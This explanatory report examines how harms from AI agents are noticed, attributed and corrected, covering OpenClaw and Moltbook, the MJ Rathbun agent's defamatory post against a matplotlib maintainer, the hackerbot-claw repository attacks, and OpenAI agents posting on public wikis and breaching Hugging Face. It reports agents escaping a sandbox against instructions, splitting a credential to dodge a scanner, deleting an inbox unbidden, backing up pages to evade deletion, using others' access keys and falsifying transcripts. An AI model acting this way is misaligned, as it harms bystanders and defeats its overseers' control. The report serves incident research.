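# Unattributed harms from third-party AI agents and the gaps in incident reporting

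## What is in dispute about failures of third-party agents?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable models and test them before release, but they cannot test everything people build with them. Hobbyists and firms connect the models to their own software, give them their passwords and leave the resulting agents running. Some of these agents do damage. People disagree about whether anyone learns from it. The disagreement matters because much of the case for releasing AI systems step by step rests on the expectation that small failures will show up in time to prevent large ones.

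### The parts of an agent

Suppose a hobbyist installs OpenClaw to help with her mail. OpenClaw is a free program that appeared in late 2025 and runs on the user's own machine. According to Transformer's *Moltbook isn’t an AI zoo. It’s an unsecured AI biolab*, it turns models such as Claude into personal assistants with access to almost anything. She pays Anthropic to use Claude, gives OpenClaw her mail password and lets it use the shell. When she texts a request, OpenClaw sends it to Claude with standing instructions and saved notes, and Claude returns text. If the text contains a command, OpenClaw runs it and sends the result back to Claude. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

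Claude is the model in this arrangement, and Anthropic, which trained it, is the developer. OpenClaw is the scaffold, the software around the model that prompts it, stores its memory and connects it to tools. The hobbyist is the operator, and her agent is a third-party agent because she is not the developer. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "developer" more broadly, to include people who build scaffolds. An incident is an event in which an agent's actions cause harm or contribute to it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses a similar definition. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.

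There are real people like the hobbyist. In February 2026, Willison (2026), who blogs about AI and programming, quoted Summer Yue, an OpenClaw user who had told her agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. This failure was relatively easy to learn about because the operator was also the victim, saw it happen, knew whose agent it was, and told the public.

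If, instead, the hobbyist's agent forwards a private letter to the wrong contact overnight and she never checks her "sent" folder, the recipient sees an odd message from a person he knows. The mail company has a record of an ordinary e-mail. Chan and colleagues note that a tool's provider sees only the outputs that concern its own service, while whoever serves the model could in principle see all the inputs but, for privacy reasons, may choose not to store them. Several parties each have part of the evidence, but none has a reason to look for the rest.

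### The early-warning claim

OpenAI argues that using AI systems in the world helps people learn to make them safe. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected general AI to arrive in a single leap, so it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, out of caution. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If progress is continuous, the failures of today's systems help prepare for later ones, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In an older statement, *Language model safety and misuse*, OpenAI reports that misuse of its models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are useful for later systems but not definitive.

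The most detailed recent support comes from OpenAI itself. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods, and that failed in ways none of the existing tests had covered. In one run, staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to submit them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the environment meant to isolate it from outside systems, and made the public submission. In another run, it split an access credential into two pieces to avoid detection by a scanner.

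OpenAI paused access and built new tests from these failures. It trained the model to retain instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can halt it. When staff replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be low severity. The company was assessing its own fixes, and on few cases. Still, it completed the process from failure to correction, which it says was possible because the deployment was limited and monitored.

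Early in 2026 commentators extended the argument to agents that no laboratory supervised. They were responding to Moltbook, a social network for agents, many of them running on OpenClaw. Its database was open to the public, along with the keys that let anyone post as any agent. In *Welcome to Moltbook*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the network as an experiment that would expose failure modes while the damage fell almost entirely on people who had chosen the risk, and thought it "very good that we have this demonstration now rather than later". He quoted another commentator, Samuel Hammond, who was grateful that the security problems were coming to light "while the stakes are relatively low" and called the process "iterative derployment". Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, made much the same argument in an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, saying it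 was better for this to happen in 2026 than in 2030, when AI might be good enough to be frightening.

The strongest version of the early-warning claim is that tests before release cannot cover what happens once users add tools, write their own prompts and build scaffolds. Chan and colleagues also stress this limit. On this view, thousands of operators try combinations that no laboratory would think of, with agents weak enough that most failures lose someone an inbox or some money. Developers and scaffold-makers learn from each failure what to fix, and make the fixes before stronger models arrive. Holding agents back would only postpone the same failures until they would do more harm.

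This argument involves two different benefits of failures. The first is alarm, because spectacular failures alert the public and policymakers. The second is correction, in which somebody changes a model or a scaffold so that the failure does not recur. Alarm does not require anyone to know which model was running, and may not even require the story to be true, but it depends on how the public reacts. A commenter on *Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 essay about agents that could copy themselves, hoped that poor defences at first would produce a fitting level of public alarm, and the reply was that the public did not seem that rational. Correction requires far more information, and the opposing case is about correction.

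### From failure to correction

Some people who watched the same events expected nobody to learn from them. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) invoked the normalisation of deviance, in which people who keep getting away with a risk come to treat it as normal. He predicted that users would take bigger and bigger risks until something terrible happened. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Transformer quoted, described how this happens: organisations mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof that they are secure. If he is right, the operator counts a failure that nobody notices as a success and loosens the controls.

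The opposing case is that several things must happen before a failure can lead to a correction. First, someone has to notice the failure. An agent may take many consequential steps before a person looks, and according to Chan and colleagues, some harms are visible only in aggregate. For example, an agent that screens job applicants with a slight bias produces no single event that anyone would call a failure. Someone must then recognise the event as an agent's act, not a person's mistake or an ordinary software fault, and report it. The report must contain enough information to link the event to a model and a scaffold. Ezell and colleagues find that existing public databases fall short here because they rely on voluntary and mostly public information, which usually leaves out details such as the agent's written reasoning. Finally, the finding has to reach someone who can correct the problem.

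Each step works on what the previous one let through, so the number of usable failures is a product of conditional probabilities:

U = N × P(noticed) × P(recognised, given noticed) × P(reported, given recognised) × P(attributed, given reported) × P(delivered, given attributed)

N is the number of failures, and U is the number that reach someone who can correct the cause. The numbers below are invented and assume for simplicity that U includes every attributed failure.

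| Stage | Failures remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 1,000 | |
| Noticed | 500 | 1/2 |
| Recognised as an agent's act | 250 | 1/2 |
| Reported | 50 | 1/5 |
| Attributed to a model and scaffold | 10 | 1/5 |

In the table, only one failure in a hundred becomes a usable case, although no single step looks disastrous. Doubling the share that passes any one step doubles the number of usable cases, provided the later shares stay the same. For example, there would be 20 usable cases if operators noticed all 1,000 failures, or if victims reported 100 of the 250 they recognised. The later shares might fall, though, because the failures that people currently miss are probably also harder to recognise and trace. The steps also differ in how much improving them could help. Noticing every failure would only double the number of usable cases, whereas reporting every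 recognised failure or attributing every reported one would multiply it by five.

The ten traced cases are also a skewed sample. Suppose that half of the 1,000 failures are obvious, like a deleted inbox, and half are subtle, like the misdirected letter. People notice 450 of the obvious ones and 50 of the subtle ones. If the same shares as before make it through each later step, nine of the ten traced cases are obvious failures and one is subtle. A developer who read those ten reports would conclude that subtle failures are rare, when they make up half of the total.

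Proponents reasonably reply to the arithmetic that nobody needs to see every failure. A fault in a widely used model or scaffold will cause many failures, and a single well-documented case may be enough to find it. If each failure has an independent chance p of becoming usable, the chance that a fault behind k failures yields at least one usable case is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the invented example, a loud failure has a 9 in 500 chance of becoming usable, so a loud fault that causes 300 failures has a chance of over 99 per cent of yielding a usable case. A quiet failure has a 1 in 500 chance, so a quiet fault that causes 300 failures has a chance of about 45 per cent. A fault that causes only one or two failures, however grave, will probably stay hidden whether it is loud or quiet. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the dangerous faults of future agents will be loud and frequent while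 they still do little harm.

The chain can also include events that were not failures. Mowshowitz recounts a story that spread widely in the first days of Moltbook, in which a user told his OpenClaw agent to save the environment and the agent flooded the site with lectures. The user said it then locked him out of his own accounts until a friend unplugged the small computer it ran on. One observer asked which model was involved, but the exchange Mowshowitz reprints contains no answer. The same observer wondered whether the story was a joke, and Mowshowitz guessed that it began as one and got out of hand. Steinberger also questioned how many of the alarming posts on Moltbook came from agents acting alone and how many came from people telling an agent what to write.

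### Three kinds of missing link

In that story, the public knew the scaffold's name and the operator's online handle but not which model was used. Attribution consists of separate findings, and the harm from a gap depends on which finding is missing.

If nobody identifies the model behind a failed agent, the developer doesn't know which model to retrain and has no reason to write a new test, and every other agent built on that model keeps the fault. There may also be more than one model to identify, because an agent can switch models. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) describes a Moltbook post about how it feels to change identity when the underlying model switches from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, a model from a different developer. Clark, who works at Anthropic, also writes that the ability to control agents through a company's platform "drops to zero" once open-weight models, which anyone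 can download and run, become good enough to drive such agents. An investigator could then identify the model correctly and still find nobody able to correct the copies in use.

When an incident report omits the scaffold, readers are likely to blame the model for a fault in someone else's code. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because its scaffold does not show it all the error messages. More training would not fix that problem. The same mistake can happen when a report omits how the user configured the agent. Steinberger complained that some users put OpenClaw's control page on the open internet against the written advice, and that some newcomers installed the program without knowing what a terminal was.

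If only the operator is unknown, a developer may still learn something about its model, but nobody can switch the agent off, ask what instructions it had, or claim compensation. Often only the operator holds the full activity log, which records the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. Without the operator, it can therefore also be unclear which model and scaffold the agent used.

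Filling all three gaps does not guarantee an explanation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. Although the company had its training records and complete access to the system, it could say only that several changes may have combined to cause the problem, according to Ezell and colleagues.

### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence for the early-warning claim would be a documented case in which a third-party agent fails, someone identifies the model and scaffold, the developer or scaffold-maker makes a change that it links to the failure, and failures of that kind become rarer. Such a case would count for more if the failure had drawn little public attention. The claim would also be stronger if people who search independently for agent failures found few that the developers did not already know about.

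The same search would support the objectors if it turned up many failures that no operator had disclosed. Their case would also be stronger if faults recurred in the same scaffold long after the first public report, or if harms came to light only because a victim had the skill to investigate. Counts of reports do little to settle the dispute, because a rising count may mean more agents, worse agents or more diligent reporters, and a low count may mean either that agents are safe or that observers are missing failures.

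OpenAI's account of July 2026 is good evidence that failures can be traced and corrected when one company trains the model, runs the agent and keeps the records, but it does not show that this happens for the hobbyist. OpenClaw's early history is closer to her situation. Steinberger said that the security researchers who looked for flaws in his project were giving him free research. He hired one who had sent a fix with his complaint, and he arranged for automated checks of the add-ons that users share. He has a stake in this account, both as the program's author and because, as Willison (2026) noted in mid-February, he was about to join OpenAI. The corrections seem real, but they came largely from experts who attacked the software on purpose and knew exactly what they were attacking. The same is true of the academics described in Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly*, who gave OpenClaw agents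 simulated personal data inside a sealed virtual machine and then tried to subvert them. Open release made this work easier, but the work did not depend on an ordinary user noticing that something had gone wrong, so it tells us little about how many ordinary failures reach someone who can fix them.

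## What happens when an agent of unknown ownership harms someone?

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. The incident became public without any researcher looking for it. The victim noticed at once, knew he was dealing with an agent, and had the time and skill to investigate. He still could not find out who ran it or which model it used, and much of what he later learned came from an anonymous person whose statements he could not check.

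### The attack and the search for its source

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language, downloaded about 130 million times a month. On 10 February, he closed a code change proposed by a GitHub account named crabby-rathbun. He called the closure routine in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the case. The project required a human who understood the code to take responsibility for every new contribution. Shambaugh had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it.

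Early on Wednesday the agent published a post of about 1,100 words on its own blog, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and looked for personal information about him elsewhere online. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and presented invented details as fact. A second post listed lessons from the episode, including "Research is weaponizable". The agent later posted an apology and kept proposing code to other projects.

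Shambaugh could see the agent's public actions, but not its model, instructions or owner. In his first post, published by Thursday, 12 February, he asked whoever had deployed the agent to get in touch, anonymously if they preferred. He wanted to know which model it ran on and what was in its SOUL.md, the text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality. He also suggested that readers who weren't sure whether the agent was theirs should check.

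He had few other places to ask. Setting up an OpenClaw agent required no registration, and Moltbook required only an unverified X account. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw as working with any language model and storing all its data on the user's machine, with no central server in between. So OpenClaw's makers had no central log to search. The public traces did at least point to the scaffold. On the same Thursday, Willison (2026) noted in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the account's profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji of the sort associated with OpenClaw, and concluded that the agent appeared to run on it.

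By Friday, the news site Ars Technica had added a second falsehood to the story by covering the attack with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them. About a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. Nobody had claimed ownership of the agent. Shambaugh asked for someone to chart the account's activity, hoping to learn how it operated.

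Robert Lehmann, a reader, responded with a spreadsheet that showed how to do this from public GitHub data. Shambaugh extended the method and published the result the following week. The account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack came eight hours in. He learned less from analyzing the activity by time of day, because the agent was often answering other people and the pattern seemed to reflect when Americans were online. To guard against false claims of ownership, he asked anyone who said the agent was theirs to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

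### The operator's account

About six days after the attack, an anonymous statement from the operator appeared on the agent's blog. According to Shambaugh, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent had its own accounts and ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the operator's own files. This setup protected the operator's personal data but not the people the agent dealt with.

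The operator described very light supervision. The agent had instructions to set itself reminders to look for projects, fix bugs, propose changes and answer comments. It also kept the blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. The operator's replies were five or ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people had reacted badly, the operator told it to act more professionally and apparently did nothing else.

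In the middle of this denial, the operator wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the surrounding sentences suggest "did not". A missing word is by far the most likely explanation, though an outsider would need the operator's messages to confirm it.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, push back when it was right and champion free speech. It also forbade leaking private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate text people use to defeat a model's safety training. The operator may not have written all of it, because OpenClaw's default file invites the agent to revise it. The operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added or changed, and mentioned that the agent had spent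 time on Moltbook early on.

About the model, the operator said only that the agent had switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything the agent did. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported the model switching and the use of a virtual machine as facts, though both claims come from the anonymous statement. If the agent did switch between providers, a model developer that searched its own records would find at most part of the agent's history, and that part might not include the writing of the attack.

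The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked for the agent to stop and asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. The account then became inactive.

### What the public record contains

The case is *Incident 1373* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The entry gives the date as 11 February and lists an "Unknown deployer of MJ Rathbun" and an "Unknown large language model".

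That wording was still in place in mid-June 2026, four months after the attack, although the entry had grown to six reports by then. One of them, in the database since at least mid-March, was the post in which Shambaugh set out the operator's statement. The summary and structured fields were therefore out of date, even though the list of reports had kept up with events.

The old wording is still literally correct, because the operator never gave a name and Shambaugh's account of the statement names no model. But a reader who stops at the summary will not learn that somebody claimed the agent, that several models may have been involved, or that a personality file exists. The fields are also imprecise. They list OpenClaw and Moltbook as developers of the system, and matplotlib and GitHub among the implicated AI systems, so a count of incidents by system would attribute this incident to the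 victim's own software.

The evidence for each link in the case varies a good deal:

| Link | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Attack to GitHub account | The account posted a link to it | Established |
| Account to scaffold | The agent's self-identification, its emoji, the operator's statement | Well supported, without a technical check |
| Account to the author of the statement | The statement appeared on the agent's blog | Control of the blog is likely; identity unknown |
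| Agent to its SOUL.md | Copies from the operator and the agent | Rests on the operator's side |
| Agent to several models | The operator's statement | Rests on an anonymous claim |
| Attack to one particular model | None public | Open |
| Attack to an instruction from the operator | The operator's denial and indirect evidence | Open |

The account went silent after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. This gives some further support to the third link, since a hoaxer with no control over the agent could not have stopped it. Shambaugh still described the operator as unverifiable.

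### Who decided on the attack?

Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval. He estimated a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered the attack or foresaw and approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while pretending to be an agent. These are the personal estimates of the attack's target, but he published the evidence for each so that others can assess it.

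A human author is the least plausible of the three explanations. A person would have had to keep up regular activity for 59 hours and to research and write two posts of around a thousand words in quick succession, which Shambaugh thought too fast for anyone working by hand. The posts also had the usual marks of AI prose, whereas the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a wandering argument. The apostrophes differed too, curly in the statement and straight in the posts. The reasons to suspect a human author are mostly general. No agent was known to have done such a thing before, and researchers at Tsinghua University had estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

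Telling whether an agent acted alone or followed orders is much harder, because most of the evidence fits both. An agent that works unattended for 59 hours can still receive a one-line order in the seventh hour. The speed and style of the posts show what produced the text, but not whether the agent or a person decided to write it.

Some other evidence comes from channels the operator could control. The agent left comments on GitHub saying that guidance came only after the incident, but Shambaugh found the main comment confused because the agent also claimed in it to have deployed itself. The agent's posted copy of SOUL.md matches the operator's, apart from some missing lines at the end, but anyone with access to the blog could have arranged that match.

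This leaves arguments about motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if a troll were using it, and the attack stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was monitoring the blog. In favour of human direction, the operator waited six days to come forward and then stayed anonymous. Somebody also launched a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN an hour or two after the story began to spread, so someone could have profited from the attention, although Shambaugh suspected unconnected opportunists. One of his readers thought the attack's tone was too different from that of the agent's other posts, and guessed that a person was role-playing through the agent.

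When Schneier shared the story on his security blog in *Malicious AI* (2026), a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He was right that the prompt would be the decisive evidence. Shambaugh's first two explanations add up to a 95 per cent probability that an agent wrote the text, and the public traces support that. His 75 per cent probability that nobody asked for the text depends much more on believing the operator.

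Even if the operator is telling the truth, it is unclear where the hostility came from. Some lines of the SOUL.md sound human, such as the misspelt "Your a scientific programming God!", while others read like AI text. The operator may have written a combative file, or the agent may have gradually made it combative through its own edits. Dated copies of the file could show which happened, and Shambaugh had asked for its history. They would not show how much the model contributed to the hostility, because two models given the same file might respond differently to a rejection, one politely and the other by retaliating.

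Shambaugh argued that the model's role was troubling in either case, because ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a piece when someone asks on their websites. A reader replied that people would ask for an emotional argument against discrimination rather than use the words "hit piece". Without the model's name and the actual prompt, nobody can compare the agent's behavior with that of the chatbots.

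Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little, because personal harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. That is fair from the victim's side, but a developer deciding what to change would still need to know which explanation is true, because a model that follows a malicious operator's instructions has a different fault from one that retaliates unprompted.

### An agent that named its model

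Later that month another GitHub account, hackerbot-claw, began breaking into software projects. Its profile described it as an "autonomous security research agent powered by claude-opus-4-5" and asked for cryptocurrency donations, according to *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma's (2026) report for the security company StepSecurity. On 2 March Robinson (2026) circulated a high-severity warning about the campaign, *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*, through the Open Source Security Foundation.

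Datadog, a company that makes monitoring software, was one of the targets and confirmed the attacks from its own records. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper count 16 proposed code changes, two issue reports and eight comments from the account, across nine repositories (projects' stores of code) in six organisations between 27 February and 2 March. At Datadog, the intruder ran code in one automated process but exposed no secrets. Trivy, a widely used security scanner, suffered much more damage. Sharma reports that a stolen credential led to the takeover of its repository and the deletion of years of releases.

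The investigators had unusually good evidence. The account later vanished from GitHub, but its full activity log remained available, and an archived copy exists. The log records what the account did on GitHub, but not the operator's prompts or the model's reasoning. Sharma and Hamsen et al. therefore both took the model's name from the account's profile, where its owner could have typed anything. SC Media's *AI bot facilitates sweeping GitHub repository compromise* rightly presented the name as the bot's claim, reporting that it "touts itself" as running on Claude. Sharma treats the bot's autonomy as a fact, whereas Hamsen et al. write more carefully of the attacker "or the AI model embodying it".

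Neither investigation named an operator. The word "claw" and the lobster emoji hint at OpenClaw, but anyone can copy a name and an emoji. The claim about the model is still of some use as a lead because it gives Anthropic a reason to search its records, whereas MJ Rathbun's victim did not know which company to ask. A successful search might also lead to a customer account.

Datadog did not need any of these answers to protect itself, because its engineers could see what the account had done to their system. They fixed the vulnerability the same day.

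## How have outsiders found agent activity that its operator had not disclosed?

The organisations training or testing the models ran the agents in this section, so these were not third-party agents. These organisations were AI developers, chiefly OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In each case one organisation set the task and could keep every log, so attribution should have been about as easy as it can be. Yet outsiders found weeks of activity on public websites that OpenAI had not disclosed, and they had to work out whose agents were responsible without seeing the logs.

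### The search that led to DseWiki

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Four researchers then searched the open internet for other agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had tipped them off and that they were not auditing OpenAI.

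The investigators chose where to look by guessing which sites an agent could use. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes their appendix describing this. They asked Kimi K3, a language model, which kinds of website software might accept text from visitors who were only supposed to read. Its answer included forums, bulletin boards and early wikis (sites that visitors can edit). They probed each category with a script and asked for well-known examples. In late August they found agent activity on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers.

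The agents had been posting answers for one another on DseWiki, apparently because their tasks had a time limit. The researchers think OpenAI had given them hard research questions and allowed them to read the web but not post on it.

Willison dates the agents' first test edits, on another wiki, to 11 May and their first posts on DseWiki to 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June they detected that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

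The moderator noticed the posts nine days after the first one appeared, but treated them as spam. About twelve more weeks passed before anyone outside OpenAI recognised them as the work of a swarm of agents.

News accounts differ on the number of posts. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages there, posted under 3,700 names. The most likely explanation is in the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*, which says the 15,000 edits were on DseWiki alone and the 18,000 posts were the researchers' total across several public wikis. The accounts also differ on whether the activity lasted six weeks or two months, possibly because some count from the first DseWiki edits and others from the earlier test edits.

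### Linking the posts to OpenAI

*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The names alone were weak evidence, like hackerbot-claw's claim to run on Claude. But a hoaxer would have had to keep up the pretense over thousands of posts, many of them about dull statistical questions.

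The server addresses helped a little more. Centrum.cz reports that 98.5 per cent of the suspect edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies. The concentration still suggested one operator running many agents, since edits by hobbyists using their own machines would have come from many different home addresses.

According to Nolan, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses looked at the wiki. The researchers inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down. This is the most telling evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, because an impostor could choose a username but would struggle to arrange a visit from OpenAI just before the activity stopped. The burst of edits in July complicates the inference slightly, because whoever stopped the agents in June either missed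 some or later started more.

The researchers could not prove that the agents were OpenAI's, because they had only the posts and OpenAI alone held the agents' reasoning text. They described the link to the company as an educated guess. When their report came out on Friday, 4 September, an OpenAI spokesperson would not say whether the agents were the company's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). OpenAI complained that Reuters and the researchers had both refused to show it the findings in advance, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The next day it acknowledged that its agents had written to "several internet sites", in a statement reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

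OpenAI has not said when it first knew of the episode. *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that the researchers suggested June, based on the visits. *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (Reuters, 2026) reports that officials had learned of it only "weeks ago". Both could be right if engineers stopped the agents in June and senior staff heard about it later. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when it arrived. Outsiders do not know how OpenAI found the agents, so Stan's claim that no automated monitoring caught them goes further than the evidence.

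The company did not disclose the wiki incident because it regarded it as misalignment, meaning a system's failure to follow human intentions, and had already published similar examples. That is reasonable if disclosure is meant to tell researchers what behaviour to expect. But it does not help the owner of a wiki full of strange edits, who cannot tell from a general description that the agents were on his site or whom to ask about them. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that OpenAI had not been in touch, although DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

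### More sites within days

Other people began using the researchers' data within hours of its publication. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave it to his own AI agent and told the agent to search elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that soon listed at least 14 sites with likely agent activity, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*.

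By 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman of Reuters had reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Some had found strings of text from DseWiki on other sites from around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer prevalence in Iowa. In a few cases they traced the activity to Azure addresses. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found at least 10 sites, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18, and Von Arx's group had credible evidence for 23. These lists overlap, and Reuters could not verify every entry, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than 10.

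Many of the sites were tiny. One was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher in Massachusetts had set up in 2008, where the agents made close to 30 edits between May and July (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). Two others were the personal websites of Polish tech workers. None of these owners answered Reuters, so it is unclear whether they had noticed anything. DeGraff also found that agents had used other people's access keys to collect public crime statistics from an FBI site. The keys' owners would have had even less reason to notice, because the agents left nothing on any page they owned.

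The later searches were quick because DseWiki had supplied a sample to match. Matching that sample worked well for finding more of the same swarm but poorly for finding other operators' agents, which would use other names and work on other questions. Wiedermann-Möller thought DseWiki might be one of many such sites and wanted a way to find the rest. Von Arx said of the total, "We have no idea how much is out there."

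The posts were visible, but Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company and that much of the activity still lacked independent confirmation. OpenAI's acknowledgement did little to resolve this because it did not name the "several" sites. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, some involving agents that used websites or software repositories to communicate. The company described the six as an initial set, not a full account of known cases, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*.

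### How long attribution took elsewhere

The Hugging Face attack was attributed much sooner. It began on 11 July, and OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible eight or nine days later. Willison dates the discovery to 19 July. OpenAI says it disclosed the incident publicly "the very next day", and an analysis for company lawyers on Mondaq dates the disclosure to 21 July, which would put the discovery on 20 July. Agents gained access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and the government did not hear about it until September.

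| Case | Activity began | Outsiders learned whose agents were involved | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July, from OpenAI | 10 days |
| DseWiki | 24 May | 5 September, when OpenAI confirmed it | 15 weeks |
| Medicare portal | June | September, when the government was told | At least 2 months |

These intervals include both the time an operator needs to trace an event and the time it takes to tell anyone, so a long interval does not show that tracing was hard. If the researchers are right about the June visits, OpenAI traced the wiki posts within about a month, so for most of the 15 weeks it knew about them and had not disclosed them. OpenAI says it treated the Hugging Face incident as a conventional security breach and immediately began working with the victim. It put the wiki posts in a different category, for which it had no settled disclosure rule.

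Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had missed an earlier chance to notice what its agents were doing. The agents had already caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. Security staff investigated, fixed the flaw and let the tests resume, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had not understood what they had found, according to The Indian Express. The staff had full access to the system and knew that agents were using it, but they treated the outage as an ordinary fault rather than a warning about the agents' behaviour.

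Attributing the break-in to OpenAI was also much simpler than finding out which agents had done what. OpenAI brought in three outside researchers to investigate, two from the nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days at the company's offices with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The experiment had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. The investigators estimated that about 1,200 of them had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also identified the agent that set up the board.

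No outsider could have reached that level of detail from public traces, but the investigators still made mistakes and left gaps. They first took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they never found out why so many agents had stopped early on 12 July. About 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to give most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

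OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact non-public information from their report, though the investigators wrote that they had disclosed any redactions important to their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the laboratories' goodwill for future access. The investigators acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting scrutiny had affected some of their judgement calls, but they stood by their findings.

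### An evaluator with its own logs

The UK AI Security Institute was in a better position because it ran the agents and wanted to publish what they did. On 4 August 2026 it reported on tests of hacking ability in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. It identified 19 unsanctioned actions from the logs, in 10 of 122 runs.

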